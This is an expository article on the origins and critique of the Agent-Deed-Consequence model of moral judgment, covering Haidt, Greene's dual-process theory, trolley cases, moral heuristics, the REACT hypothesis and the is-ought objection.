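# Origins of the Agent-Deed-Consequence Model of Moral Judgment

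## Theories of moral intuition before 2014

The Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model is a theory in moral psychology about how people make quick moral judgments. Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine proposed it in *The ADC of moral judgment* (2014), published in *AJOB Neuroscience*. They argued that a person rapidly evaluates the agent, the deed and the consequences, then combines the three evaluations into one judgment. Racine directed the neuroethics research unit of the Institut de recherches cliniques de Montréal (IRCM), a biomedical research institute, and Dubljević was a postdoctoral fellow in the unit, according to IRCM's *How do we make moral judgements?* (2014).

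### Intuition and reasoning

For much of the later twentieth century, psychologists studied moral judgment as a kind of reasoning. Lawrence Kohlberg, the most influential of them, asked people whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug that might save his dying wife, and studied the reasoning behind their answers. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Jonathan Haidt (2001) argued against this approach, claiming that people usually make the judgment first and reason about it afterwards. In his best-known example, a brother and sister on holiday decide to make love once. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people who hear the story say at once that it was wrong, and only then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception, or they mention emotional damage, which the story rules out. Many end by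 saying that they can't explain why it is wrong but know that it is, a state that Haidt and others call moral dumbfounding.

Haidt defined a moral intuition as "the sudden appearance in consciousness of a moral judgment". It comes with a feeling of good or bad, and the person is not aware of having searched for evidence, weighed it or drawn an inference. Moral reasoning, by contrast, is conscious, deliberate and effortful. According to Haidt's social intuitionist model, intuition normally causes the judgment. People reason afterwards if someone asks them for a justification, and they do so more like a lawyer defending a client than a judge weighing a case. Haidt allowed that people sometimes reason their way past a weak intuition, or acquire a competing one by imagining themselves in another person's place.

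Part of the evidence came from an earlier study in which Haidt and two colleagues asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants agreed that nobody was hurt, yet they usually called the acts wrong. Their expected discomfort at watching an act predicted their judgments better than anything they said about harm. This finding is a correlation, and it comes from taboo violations, where strong feelings are most likely, so it is weaker evidence about judgments of broken promises or careless driving. Haidt presented the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact.

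The model also left open what information goes into an intuitive process, since introspection can't show it if only the result reaches awareness. Dubljević and Racine called this the "black box" of moral intuitions.

### Three families of moral theory

Philosophers already had rival answers to the related question of what *ought* to go into a moral judgment. Suppose a murderer comes to the door and asks where an intended victim is hiding, and the person who answers the door knows. Consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their outcomes, recommends lying, because the lie saves a life and does almost no harm. Deontology is the family centred on duties and on acts that are required or forbidden. A strict deontologist may say that lying is forbidden even here, as Immanuel Kant notoriously did, while a more flexible one may put the duty to protect the innocent first. Virtue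 ethics focuses on character, such as whether the person who answers the door speaks out of courage and loyalty or out of cowardice.

In *Deciphering moral intuition*, Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018) use a version of this case to show that ordinary moral judgment is flexible. Most people will confidently say that lying is wrong, but they may reluctantly accept a lie in answer to the killer's question. Dubljević and colleagues believe this flexibility has frustrated attempts to agree on a single theory that explains and justifies moral judgment.

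Bartels (2008) points out that consequentialism and deontology often give the same answer about harmful acts, since doing harm tends to make things worse overall. To distinguish between the theories, researchers needed cases in which breaking a rule produces the better outcome.

### The trolley cases and dual-process theory

The standard cases involve a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one version, you can hit a switch and send it onto another track, where it will kill one person. Most people say you should. In the footbridge version, you stand on a bridge over the track beside a large stranger. You can stop the trolley only by pushing the stranger off, which will kill the stranger. Most people say you should not, although in both versions one person would die and five would be saved.

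One traditional explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harm intended as a goal or a means is harder to justify than harm that is merely foreseen. The stranger's body is the means of stopping the trolley, whereas the person on the side track plays no part in stopping it. But in one variant, the side track loops back towards the five, so the trolley will still kill them unless the one person's body stops it. Most people still accept turning the trolley, even though this also uses someone as a means.

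Greene et al. (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, asked why people give this pattern of answers, not which answer is correct. They proposed that the thought of pushing someone to their death engages emotion in a way that hitting a switch does not. In each of two experiments, nine people responded to 60 dilemmas while in a brain scanner. In "personal" dilemmas, like the footbridge case, the act would seriously injure particular people by some means other than deflecting an existing threat. Other moral dilemmas were "impersonal", like the switch case or keeping the money in a lost wallet. The rest, such as choosing between a bus and a train, had no moral content.

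During the personal dilemmas, brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion were more active, and some areas linked to working memory were less active. In the second experiment, participants who judged a personal act "appropriate" took longer to respond than those who judged it "inappropriate", as they would if they had to overcome an emotional response first. Response times showed no such difference for the other dilemmas.

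Joshua Greene developed these results into a dual-process theory of moral judgment. In this theory, automatic emotional reactions typically produce deontological answers, such as refusing to push, while controlled, effortful reasoning produces consequentialist ones, such as deciding to sacrifice one person for five. The theory has some support from patients with emotional deficits after brain damage, who tend to have consequentialist intuitions about the footbridge, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgments and intuitions*. Greene later argued that the emotional origin of deontological intuitions counts against deontology, but the 2001 article made no claim about which judgments are right.

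Dubljević (2015), in *An interesting time for the study of moral judgment and cognition*, described Greene's dual-process model as "on thin ice". Children between four and ten pay more attention to outcomes than to intentions, even though abstract thought develops later. Other studies linked consequentialist answers to psychopathy, Machiavellian personality traits and blood alcohol levels. The point about children seems to me a weak objection to Greene's model, because a child who judges an accident by how much was broken is not calculating lives saved and lost.

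The personality and brain-damage findings are also compatible with the theory, which predicts that people with weaker emotional aversion should be more willing to push. The alcohol result is harder to reconcile with the theory, because alcohol is unlikely to improve reasoning, but this result is also only a correlation.

### Moral grammar and moral foundations

Universal Moral Grammar, which John Mikhail and others developed, gives emotion a much smaller role. It is modelled on Noam Chomsky's linguistics, in which speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule. As *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment* (Demaree-Cotton and Kahane, 2018) summarises the view, people unconsciously work out who caused what, by which action and with what intention, and then apply innate moral principles. Consistent with this, Hauser (2007) reports a study in which participants'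 answers to moral dilemmas followed the doctrine of double effect, yet most participants could not give a justification that accounted for their answers. The answers also varied little with age, sex, education or religion, within a limited sample. The evidence for a dedicated moral faculty in the brain is weaker, because the networks active in moral judgment overlap heavily with those for emotion, memory and understanding other minds (Demaree-Cotton and Kahane, 2018).

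Moral Foundations Theory grew out of Haidt's social intuitionism. According to Wikipedia's *Jonathan Haidt*, he began work on it in 2004 and developed it with Craig Joseph and Jesse Graham to identify the most important categories of moral intuition. The early version had five: harm and care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. Haidt and Graham argued in 2007 that political conservatives have moral intuitions that liberals may fail to recognise. The theory sorts intuitions by the value at stake. Its five categories do not separate, for example, a person's disloyal character from a single disloyal act or the damage that follows.

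### Heuristics

Research on heuristics in factual judgment offered another way to study the hidden processes behind moral intuition. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that gives a quick answer from limited information. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how many words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and how many would have "n" as their second-to-last letter. People tend to give a higher number for "ing" because those words come to mind more easily. The true number cannot be higher, since every word that ends in "ing" also has "n" as its second-to-last letter.

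Kahneman and Shane Frederick later called the general mechanism attribute substitution. A person faced with a hard question answers an easier, related one instead, usually without noticing. Here, people judge how common the words are by how easily examples come to mind.

In 2005 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that moral judgment also relies on heuristics. Much of everyday morality consists of simple rules, such as not lying and keeping promises, which work well in common situations. They lead to mistakes when people apply them in situations where the reason behind the rule no longer holds. Someone who refuses to lie to a murderer asking where his intended victim is hiding would be making this kind of mistake.

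Anyone can check an estimate of the number of words on a page by counting them, but consequentialists and deontologists disagree about the standard for calling a moral intuition a mistake. A consequentialist can call deontological rules crude shortcuts to good outcomes, and a deontologist can reply that consequentialism is itself a shortcut that often fails. Sunstein tried to avoid this problem by looking for errors that people with different moral theories could all recognise. Dubljević and Racine later used attribute substitution in their own model to explain how people form moral intuitions in general.

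### Separating consequences, action and intention

If moral judgment draws on several shortcuts, an experiment might be able to tell them apart. For *Consequences, Action, and Intention as Factors in Moral Judgments* (2006), Schaich Borg, Hynes and colleagues scanned the brains of 24 young adults at Dartmouth College as they read 36 scenarios. Twenty-four scenarios involved harm to people, and 12 involved harm to valued possessions, such as a field of wildflowers. After each scenario, participants answered whether the act was wrong and whether they would do it.

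The scenarios offered three kinds of choice. In some, the choice was between two actions, one of which harmed more people than the other. In others, acting and doing nothing did equal harm. For example, you are locked in a room, and three strangers will be shot if you do nothing, but three different strangers will be shot if you push a button. In the rest, acting would harm fewer people than doing nothing. Within each kind, the researchers varied whether the harm was an intended means or a foreseen side effect, and whether the language was plain or dramatic.

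All three factors affected the answers. Participants said they would act in only 9% of cases when action and inaction would kill the same number of people, but in 31% when acting would save lives overall. They were also much less willing to cause harm as a means than as a side effect.

The brain results only partly fit Greene's pairing of deontology with emotion. Reluctance to act is a deontological response, yet the equal-harm choices produced more activity in areas associated with cognition, and less in areas associated with emotion, than matching scenarios about possessions. The pattern reversed when that reluctance conflicted with saving more lives. Intended harm also produced more emotion-related activity than unintended harm. Schaich Borg and colleagues concluded that their data were consistent with separate heuristics and brain systems for consequences, action and intention.

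That conclusion needs some caution because the sample was small, the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons across the whole brain, and brain activity did not predict which answer a participant gave. As Demaree-Cotton and Kahane stress, a single brain area takes part in many psychological processes, so activity in an "emotional" area is uncertain evidence of emotion. The behavioural results, which do not depend on inferring emotion from brain activity, show that people respond to more than one feature of a case.

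### The missing agent

None of these theories consistently included a person's character alongside the act and its outcome. Greene's theory explained two kinds of response, one to harmful acts and one to numbers of lives. Universal Moral Grammar added intention, but as a property of the act. Haidt defined moral judgments as evaluations of actions or character, but the social intuitionist model did not explain how the two combine. In IRCM's announcement, Racine made the broader complaint that no theory could yet "fully make sense of the numerous studies" on moral judgment.

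The design of the experiments helps to explain why these theories left out the agent's character. In the trolley cases, and in the sample scenarios that Schaich Borg and colleagues published, the agent is "you". Participants learn nothing about whether the person acting is kind or cruel, so researchers can't tell from their answers whether character affects moral judgment. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) tested three principles about harm: that action is worse than omission, that intended harm is worse than a side effect, and that harm through physical contact is worse than harm without it. Each principle concerns how the harm comes about and applies regardless of the agent's character.

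Such experiments leave out the agent's character and motives, which can be varied in the case of the murderer at the door. The person who lies to the murderer could be a loyal friend, or a blackmailer who wants the victim alive only to keep collecting money. The lie is the same and the victim survives in both cases, but many people would probably judge them differently.

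## The 2014 model and how it turns cues into a judgment

People who judge the loyal friend and the blackmailer differently must be evaluating the person as well as the lie and its result. In Dubljević and Racine's model, details of a situation trigger unconscious processes that make these three evaluations, and the person judging becomes aware only of the combined judgment.

The steps are easier to follow with a more ordinary lie, from a story Dubljević and colleagues wrote for their 2018 experiments. A man steps on a bloody needle, and a doctor who suspects syphilis takes a blood sample. Depending on the version, the man has been faithful or unfaithful to his wife for years, and he goes home and either lies to her about what the doctor said or tells her the truth. Two weeks later he learns either that it was a false alarm or that he is ill and his wife has the first symptoms.

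### Easier questions in place of a hard one

People who judge the husband want to know how much blame or praise he deserves. A full answer could depend on why he lied, what he owed his wife, how likely he was to infect her and what she would have done if she had known. Dubljević and Racine used attribute substitution to explain how people answer quickly. In their account, people rely on information that is easier to get, just as they judge how common words are by how easily examples come to mind. They judge the husband by whether he has been a good husband, whether he lied and whether anyone is ill.

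*Two Types of Heuristics in Moral Decision Making* (Nadurak, 2018) summarises Kahneman and Frederick's three conditions for attribute substitution: the attribute people want to assess is hard to access, a related one comes to mind easily, and conscious thought does not reject the answer. The ADC model fits these conditions fairly well. It is hard to work out how blameworthy the husband is, but easy to notice that he lied. Dubljević and colleagues also allow that conscious processes may monitor and correct a quick judgment. For example, someone who condemns the husband at once might soften on learning that he only wanted to wait for the test result.

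But Nadurak doubts that following a moral rule involves substitution. A person who has a chance to lie, remembers the rule "don't lie" and refrains is asking "Is this a lie?" and answering exactly that question. Nadurak keeps the term "attribute substitution" for cases in which people rely on something they would not, on reflection, accept as a moral reason. For example, a colleague asks for help hiding a small financial abuse, and the person decides that helping is right because he feels sympathy for the colleague. Someone who considers only the consequences of helping is also taking a shortcut, but is using part of the morally relevant information instead of replacing it.

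Nadurak was criticising Sunstein, but the objection also applies to the ADC model. Motives, rules and consequences are all on Nadurak's list of morally relevant considerations, so a person who considered all three would come close to what he calls a comprehensive assessment, leaving out only such matters as how free the agent was and what alternatives were available. Dubljević and Racine could reply that "Did he lie?" is still an easier question than "How much blame does he deserve?" That reply is good if someone looks only at the lie, but weaker if people combine all three evaluations, because the amount of blame may depend on little else. The rest of the mechanism doesn't depend on this dispute, since people could evaluate and combine three features of a case whether or not doing so counts as substitution.

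### REACT

The 2014 article has two separate parts. The ADC approach classifies the intuitions that moral theories and experiments capture as being about agents, deeds or consequences. REACT is a hypothesis about the mental processes that produce these intuitions. Someone could accept the classification and reject REACT, for instance by arguing that a single process evaluates all three. A list of Dubljević's grants published by NC State University (2020), where he later worked, includes a 2014 fellowship for "The ADC of moral judgment" and a separate 2015 grant for the "REACT hypothesis". The second grant suggests that he still saw REACT as something to investigate.

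The name stands for role-model entity, action analysis and consequence tallying. Dubljević and Racine proposed that cues trigger simple social heuristics, which rely on these three processes. A cue is any detail that matters morally, such as the husband's affairs. Each process takes in one kind of information and produces a positive or negative valence.

The authors offered REACT as an outline, and the names of its processes describe their inputs and outputs more than how they work. A short commentary by Dubljević and Racine (2014), *A single cognitive heuristic process meets the complexity of domain-specific moral heuristics*, gives some examples of the reasoning involved.

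The role-model entity takes in information about virtues and vices and gives the valence of the agent. A faithful husband would get A+ (positive) and an unfaithful one A− (negative). The entity's name suggests a comparison with someone admirable. The commentary describes virtue theorists as asking whether a response is appropriate for a virtuous person, and mentions people who think everyone should respond as Jesus, Buddha or Marx did.

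The input to action analysis is what the agent did, and the output is the valence of the deed. The commentary's examples are torture, which seems obviously wrong, and saving lives, which seems obviously right. The husband's lie would get D−, regardless of his reasons or the outcome.

Consequence tallying takes the good and bad outcomes as input and gives the valence of the consequences. The commentary's example is saving five people as opposed to one, regardless of the means or the character of the people involved. The false alarm would get C+ and the couple's illness would get C−.

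According to Dubljević, people compute all three aspects at the same time. Because the processes are unconscious, someone who condemns the husband could not tell by introspection how much his affairs contributed to that judgment. This would help explain moral dumbfounding, since people would know their judgment but not what produced it.

Mental shortcuts need not be unconscious, however. Nadurak (2022), in *Moral Heuristics and Two Types of Information Processing*, gives the example of a new pupil whose father has advised him to do as the respected students do. At first the pupil has to remember the advice and work out whom to copy, but with practice he copies them automatically. Similarly, a juror might deliberately consider a defendant's character, then the act, then the harm. So an experiment in which all three features affect people's judgments would support the ADC classification, but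 it would not show that the underlying processes are fast or unconscious. Researchers would need other evidence for that, such as response times or participants' failure to report what influenced them.

### Why three processes and not one

The commentary responded to a rival proposal in *The inherence heuristic* (2014), where Cimpian and Salomon argued that people tend to explain patterns by the built-in features of the things involved. For example, many people feel that girls wear pink because pink is a delicate colour, though in 1890 the *Ladies' Home Journal* advised readers to put girls in blue and boys in pink. Orange juice seems naturally suited to breakfast, but Cimpian and Salomon trace the habit largely to an advertising campaign by California fruit growers with too many oranges.

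In Cimpian and Salomon's account, people who wonder why a pattern exists first make a quick, shallow search of memory. The search mostly finds stable features of whatever they are already thinking about, such as the smell of orange juice, because these are easier to recall than historical events. People then fit what they find into a coherent story, which feels like an effortless intuition. Cimpian and Salomon thought that this heuristic could also explain some errors in moral reasoning, in which people conclude from the way things are that they ought to be that way.

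Dubljević and Racine objected to calling every inference from "is" to "ought" an error. They pointed out that David Hume, who drew attention to the gap between the two, did not present the inference as a straightforward fallacy, and they said G. E. Moore turned it into one. They also argued that moral reasoning can't avoid factual assumptions, and that some contemporary approaches to ethics deliberately adjust principles and factual claims to fit each other.

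Their other objection matters more for the ADC model. They doubted that one heuristic could explain everything from beliefs about orange juice to ethical reasoning. The inherence heuristic might be a general process, like attribute substitution, that underlies many simpler, domain-specific heuristics. In ethics these would include heuristics about agents, actions and consequences, and each would produce its own kind of error. A person who focuses on actions may refuse to lie even to a serial killer. One who focuses on consequences may approve of killing a healthy person whose organs could save five others. One who focuses on character may assume that whatever an admired figure did is right for everyone.

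These examples show that people can make different mistakes by attending to different things. They don't show that three separate processes are at work, because a single process could make all of these mistakes if it received different information each time. Yarrow Dunham, a psychologist at Yale, made a similar point against Cimpian and Salomon in another commentary on their article, suggesting that people have one general way of building explanations from whatever comes to mind and favour inherent features because those usually come to mind first. The same reasoning could apply to the ADC model, with one evaluative process that works on information about agents, deeds or consequences. The examples in Dubljević and Racine's commentary also come from philosophers' considered theories, which are indirect evidence about how most people judge quickly. Stronger evidence for REACT would be a finding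 that something disrupts one kind of evaluation and leaves the others intact.

### Combining the valences

A formula such as [A+] [D−] [C+] = [MJ+] represents the combination, where MJ stands for moral judgment. In this example, a good person does something wrong, the outcome is good, and the overall judgment is positive. A question mark means a valence is unclear.

Dubljević illustrates the notation with a real case from the 2014 article. In October 2002 police in Frankfurt arrested a man as he tried to collect a ransom for a banker's 11-year-old son. He denied knowing where the boy was. The officer in charge, afraid that the child had no food or water, threatened the suspect with serious pain. The threat worked, but the boy was already dead. Dubljević treats the officer as virtuous, the deed as wrong and the consequences as unclear, so the formula is [A+] [D−] [C?] = [MJ?]. The consequences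 and the judgment would both be clearly negative if the suspect had been innocent and the child had died, and clearly positive if the suspect had been guilty and the child had lived.

The question mark covers two kinds of uncertainty. In IRCM's announcement, Dubljević said the consequences were neither overwhelmingly good nor bad, because the suspect was guilty but the child had died. That outcome is mixed, but everyone now knows it. He also said the controversy was about what was uncertain when the officer decided, namely whether the suspect was guilty and whether the child could still be saved. The suspect's guilt isn't a consequence of the threat, although it affects how people see the harm done to him.

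A rescue also probably would not have made the judgment clearly positive for everyone. Some of the officer's critics objected to the precedent of torture in police work, and that objection would apply even if the boy had survived.

### The eight combinations

Three components, each positive or negative, give eight possible combinations. The table applies them to the husband who may have syphilis. The 2014 paper gives results for the formulas in general, so the story details in each row are only an illustration.

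| Combination | The husband | Judgment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| [A+] [D+] [C+] | Faithful, tells the truth, false alarm | MJ+ | Firm prediction |
| [A+] [D+] [C−] | Faithful, tells the truth, both become ill | MJ+ | Stated as an example |
| [A+] [D−] [C+] | Faithful, lies, false alarm | MJ+ | Stated as an example |
| [A−] [D+] [C+] | Unfaithful, tells the truth, false alarm | MJ+ | Stated as an example |
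| [A+] [D−] [C−] | Faithful, lies, both become ill | MJ− | Stated for the Frankfurt case |
| [A−] [D+] [C−] | Unfaithful, tells the truth, both become ill | MJ? | Left open |
| [A−] [D−] [C+] | Unfaithful, lies, false alarm | MJ? | Left open |
| [A−] [D−] [C−] | Unfaithful, lies, both become ill | MJ− | Firm prediction |

The two firm predictions, in which all three components agree, are the least informative because a theory based only on character, only on deeds or only on consequences would make the same predictions. Mixed cases are needed to distinguish the model from these theories. Dubljević and colleagues treated the mixed cases as a question for their experiments, even though they had formulas for some of them. They also described these formulas cautiously, writing that if the agent and the deed are good, people "may be more likely to excuse bad consequences". That could be true even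 if most people still judged the case negatively, whereas the formula gives a definite MJ+.

### What the formulas leave out

The formulas do not include weights for the three components, a threshold at which a judgment changes from negative to positive, or any measure of degree.

One simple way to supply weights and a threshold, though not one that the authors propose in these formulas, is to count each component as +1 or −1, multiply it by a weight *w*, and add the results. The judgment is positive if the total is above a threshold *t*:

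*w*<sub>A</sub>A + *w*<sub>D</sub>D + *w*<sub>C</sub>C > *t*

If all the weights are 1 and the threshold is 0, the judgment follows the majority of the cues. This gives all six stated judgments and makes both open cases negative.

But a very different rule gives the same six judgments. Suppose the agent has a weight of 0, so that character makes no difference, while the deed and the consequences have a weight of 1 each and the threshold is −1. The judgment is then positive unless the deed and the consequences are both bad, and both open cases become positive. So the six stated results rule out any theory in which a single component always decides the judgment, but they don't show that the agent, the component earlier theories had neglected, makes a difference.

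The open cases could show whether character affects the judgment. Suppose the husband tells the truth and both spouses become ill. If people approve of him when he has been faithful and condemn him when he has been unfaithful, his character has changed the judgment. Dubljević and colleagues predicted that people would find a situation more acceptable with a good agent than with a bad one, but plus and minus signs can't express this difference in degree.

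The components also lack degrees. A white lie and an act of torture are both D−. One death and five deaths are both C−, so the symbol omits the number counted in consequence tallying. The 2018 article distinguishes low-stakes from high-stakes situations, but the formulas have no symbol for the stakes.

A weighted sum would also be too simple if the components interact. A false alarm might excuse a faithful husband's lie but have no effect on how people judge an unfaithful husband's lie. The effect of the good outcome would then depend on the agent, so no fixed weight for consequences could describe it. Dubljević and colleagues looked for such interactions in their experiments.

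These gaps limit what the model can explain about moral disagreement. In IRCM's announcement, Racine suggested that the model could help with "deadlocked" issues such as abortion, which some people see as murder and others as a basic right for women. In the model's terms, these people give the deed opposite valences. But two people could agree on every valence and still reach opposite judgments if one cares more about the deed and the other about the consequences. The formulas cannot represent this disagreement without weights.

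## How the model combines virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism

Philosophers disagree about how much deeds and consequences matter, and Dubljević and Racine thought their model could explain why. In their account, the main types of moral theory developed from the same shortcuts people use in everyday judgment.

### One theory for each component

Dubljević describes virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism as each replacing the hard question of how much praise or blame someone deserves with an easier one. For virtue ethics, the easier question is whether the agent is virtuous; for deontology, whether the deed is right; and for consequentialism, whether the outcome is good. So the model links virtue ethics to the agent (A), deontology to the deed (D) and consequentialism to the consequence (C).

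The model would explain why each theory attracts people. Philosophers often defend a theory with a hypothetical case that makes one component stand out. If a lifeboat can reach either five drowning people or one, most people think about the numbers, and consequentialism looks obviously right. If a judge could prevent a riot by convicting an innocent man, the injustice stands out, which favours deontology. If two people give the same sum to charity, one out of kindness and the other to impress an employer, the difference in character favours virtue ethics. People need no training in philosophy to respond to such cases. In *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles*, Dubljević (2020) states the prediction that each theory's intuitive plausibility rests on evaluations of the component it emphasises.

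The links would also explain why people reject some of each theory's verdicts, such as killing a patient for organs or telling a murderer the truth. Each verdict follows from one component, but people also react to the others. Similarly, if loving parents refuse a blood transfusion that their child needs, their good character does not make most people approve. According to Dubljević and colleagues, Dubljević and Racine used "ethical blind spots" for what a theory misses when someone applies it dogmatically.

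One common complaint about consequentialism does not fit this explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, critics call the theory too demanding because it leaves no room for going beyond one's duty. A person on an ordinary salary who gives most of it to famine relief is generous, does something admirable and saves lives, so all three components are positive. People reject the idea that everyone *must* do the same. The ADC formulas produce only a positive or negative judgment, so they can't distinguish a required act from an optional one.

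### What the theories mean by character, duty and outcome

The links between the model's components and the three theories also depend on a rough match in meaning, which is often missing. Consequentialists, for instance, can value good character because honest people tend to do more good over a lifetime, and some also count good character as part of a good outcome.

Consequentialists also compare an act with its alternatives, whereas C covers how the situation turned out. In the syphilis story, the husband may tell his wife the truth and both may still become ill. This outcome is C− in the model, but if telling the truth did not contribute to the infection, a consequentialist has no reason to count the illness against that act.

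Intention causes a similar problem for deontology. The model counts intentions as part of the agent component (A), but under the doctrine of double effect an act can be wrong because the harm is intended. Kant thought an act has moral worth only if the person does it out of duty. For many deontologists, then, part of A belongs to the evaluation of the deed.

In one common version of virtue ethics, the right act is what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances, not whatever a good person happens to do. Such a person would consider promises and who might get hurt. A virtue is also a lasting trait, but the virtue-ethics items in Dubljević and colleagues' questionnaire cover intentions, goals, aims, motives and interests, which can change from one day to the next. The husband's years of loyalty or infidelity are closer to a lasting trait, but years of infidelity are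 also a series of wrong deeds.

Agent, deed and consequence could still influence ordinary judgments in the way the model predicts. The claim that each theory grew out of a single component is harder to defend. *Goodness behind a wheel*, a 2026 study of judgments about driving, presents a looser version in which the theories give different weights to the three components. A deontologist could then care about outcomes but care more about duties, as many deontologists do. But this version also weakens the explanation of blind spots, because a deontologist who gives some weight to outcomes may well lie to the murderer.

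### Dewey's three factors

The American philosopher John Dewey had already argued in "Three Independent Factors in Morals" (1930) that morality has three sources. People have desires and must work out which ends are worth pursuing, and from this they get the idea of the good. They get the idea of duty from living among others who make claims on them, and ideas of virtue and vice from praising and blaming one another's conduct. Fesmire (2018), in *Beyond Moral Fundamentalism*, stresses that good, duty and virtue are distinct categories for Dewey and often have different origins in experience.

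Dewey criticised philosophers who looked for one basic source of moral justification. According to Fesmire (2020) in *Dewey's Independent Factors in Moral Action*, Dewey thought that moral situations vary too much for any single abstract principle to control them, and that nobody can fully predict them.

Dewey's three factors resemble the model's agent, deed and consequence components, but he was mainly describing a person deciding what to do. That person may want one thing, owe another and expect praise for a third. The ADC model mainly describes an observer judging what somebody else has done. Dewey also treated duty as a demand from other people, which a person can recognise before deciding whether the act is right. He offered no formula for combining the factors because he expected people to work through each conflict in its own circumstances. His essay supports the idea that moral judgment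 needs more than one component, but gives little reason to expect that three valences will add up to a predictable judgment.

### The trolley cases again

Dubljević and Racine rely on the model's agent component to explain the trolley cases. The stories do not describe the agent's character, but people form an impression of it anyway.

In both the switch and footbridge versions, the agent kills one person and five survive, so the natural coding for each is [D−] [C+]. Any difference in judgment would then have to come from the impression of the agent. Someone who hits a switch in an emergency can seem responsible, which makes the switch case [A+] [D−] [C+], a positive judgment under the model's formulas. Someone who is able to throw a stranger to his death can seem callous, which makes the footbridge case [A−] [D−] [C+]. This is one of the two combinations that the formulas leave open, so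 they allow for the usual condemnation of pushing but do not predict it.

This explanation fits the looping side track case better than the doctrine of double effect does. Most people still accept turning the trolley in that case, and turning it onto a looping track looks no more callous than turning it onto a straight one.

The effects of character and deed are hard to separate because people get their impression of the agent from the deed. They know little about the agent except that this person would push a stranger off a bridge, so a critic could say that they object because pushing is a worse deed than hitting a switch. An experiment could separate the two explanations by describing the agent's character. If people accept the push more readily from a devoted rescuer than from a bully, character is affecting their judgments.

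Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, points out that the version of the trolley case Greene and his colleagues tested makes "you" the driver. A driver is responsible for the trolley in a way that a bystander on a footbridge is not, so the trolley and footbridge cases differ in the agent's role as well as in the act.

### The contrast with dual-process theory

Greene's dual-process theory explains the same answers by contrasting emotion with controlled reasoning. In the ADC model, noticing that five is more than one can be as quick and intuitive as recoiling from the push. Białek, Terbeck and Handley published a short commentary, *Cognitive Psychological Support for the ADC Model of Moral Judgment*, in the same issue as the 2014 article.

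In the title of a 2017 book chapter, Dubljević asked whether it was time to abandon the "strong interpretation" of Greene's dual-process model. Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, separates the model's claim that automatic processes generate deontological judgments from its claim that controlled processes generate utilitarian ones (utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism). The ADC model is compatible with the first claim, since automatic processes could generate deontological judgments even if they generated all other moral judgments too. It conflicts with the idea that people normally need controlled reasoning to reach a utilitarian judgment.

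Dubljević also cites a study of emotion by Daniel Batson and colleagues, in which Americans read about the torture of either an American or a Sri Lankan soldier. Only the American's torture aroused strong emotion, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how wrong they judged the torture. Dubljević uses this result to argue against the view that moral judgment is nothing more than emotion. It is weaker evidence against Greene, who gives emotion a leading role in only some judgments. Torture may also seem so wrong to most people that their ratings had little room to differ.

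In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene partly revises his earlier view. He is persuaded by the psychologist Wim De Neys's argument that dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several do not involve a conflict between a fast process and a slow one. He still maintains, mostly because of studies of people with brain damage, that distinct processes generate conflicting emotional and rational responses. His revision allows for quick intuitions about outcomes, which the ADC model needs, but it does not show that people also judge the agent.

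### From how people judge to how they should judge

In McGill University's *IRCM ethics experts open the black box of moral intuitions* (2014), Racine described the project as identifying how normative ethics "can constructively inform empirical research". Using moral theories to decide what to measure is uncontroversial, but drawing moral conclusions from the measurements is much harder. People may consider agents, deeds and consequences, but whether they ought to is a separate question, as is whether the model can help settle deadlocked disputes.

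Even if people consider all three components, cases involving luck show why they might be wrong to do so. Suppose two faithful husbands tell their wives the same lie for the same reason. One turns out to be healthy, while the other infects his wife. People who use all three components will tend to judge the second husband more harshly, though the two differ only in luck. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck and disagree about whether the harsher judgment is fair. A survey showing that most people judge this way could not settle the matter, because critics of the harsher judgment already think that most people are making a mistake.

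This is a case of the is-ought gap. Berker made a more specific version of the objection in response to Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued that research on the trolley cases gives people good reason to discount their deontological intuitions but not their consequentialist ones. According to Berker, such arguments fail in one of two ways. Some rely on a bad inference from facts about the brain to moral conclusions. Others add a moral assumption, for example that a victim's distance makes no moral difference, but then the conclusion rests on that assumption and the brain findings are irrelevant. Greene later agreed, in a passage that *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* quotes, that moral conclusions based on science also need at least one non-scientific moral premise.

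The ADC model needs such a premise too, even though the studies that test it use people's judgments rather than brain scans. One candidate is that any feature most people's intuitions respond to is morally relevant. This premise would make the psychology relevant, because the psychology identifies those features, but a strict consequentialist will reject it.

The model's use of heuristics makes the premise harder to defend. If people judge character, deeds and outcomes because these are easier to assess than blameworthiness, all three could mislead. Combining them might still help, just as the average of several guesses at an animal's weight is often better than a single guess. But that works only if the errors tend to cancel out, which is hard to check without an independent measure of blameworthiness.

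### Dubljević's reply

Dubljević answered the is-ought objection in his 2020 article. He thinks the gap is a useful defence against arguments such as "women are paid less than men, and this is as it should be", which treat a social convention as a fact of nature. But he thinks critics go too far if they use it to dismiss all empirical work in ethics. Facts can limit obligations because "ought implies can", a principle usually credited to Kant. Men, for example, cannot have a duty to give birth. He also argues that people judge in line with the ADC model, and that it includes the intuitions behind three major theories. He concludes that it is reasonable to presume the model is normatively sound, and that critics have to provide evidence that it isn't.

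The principle that "ought implies can" rules out duties that people can't fulfil, but people can judge by outcomes alone, as committed consequentialists do at least on reflection. The principle would support the model only if people were unable to set character or duty aside. The presumption in the model's favour also needs more support than the fact that people combine character, duty and outcomes when they judge, since unequal pay is common too and Dubljević does not presume that it is fair.

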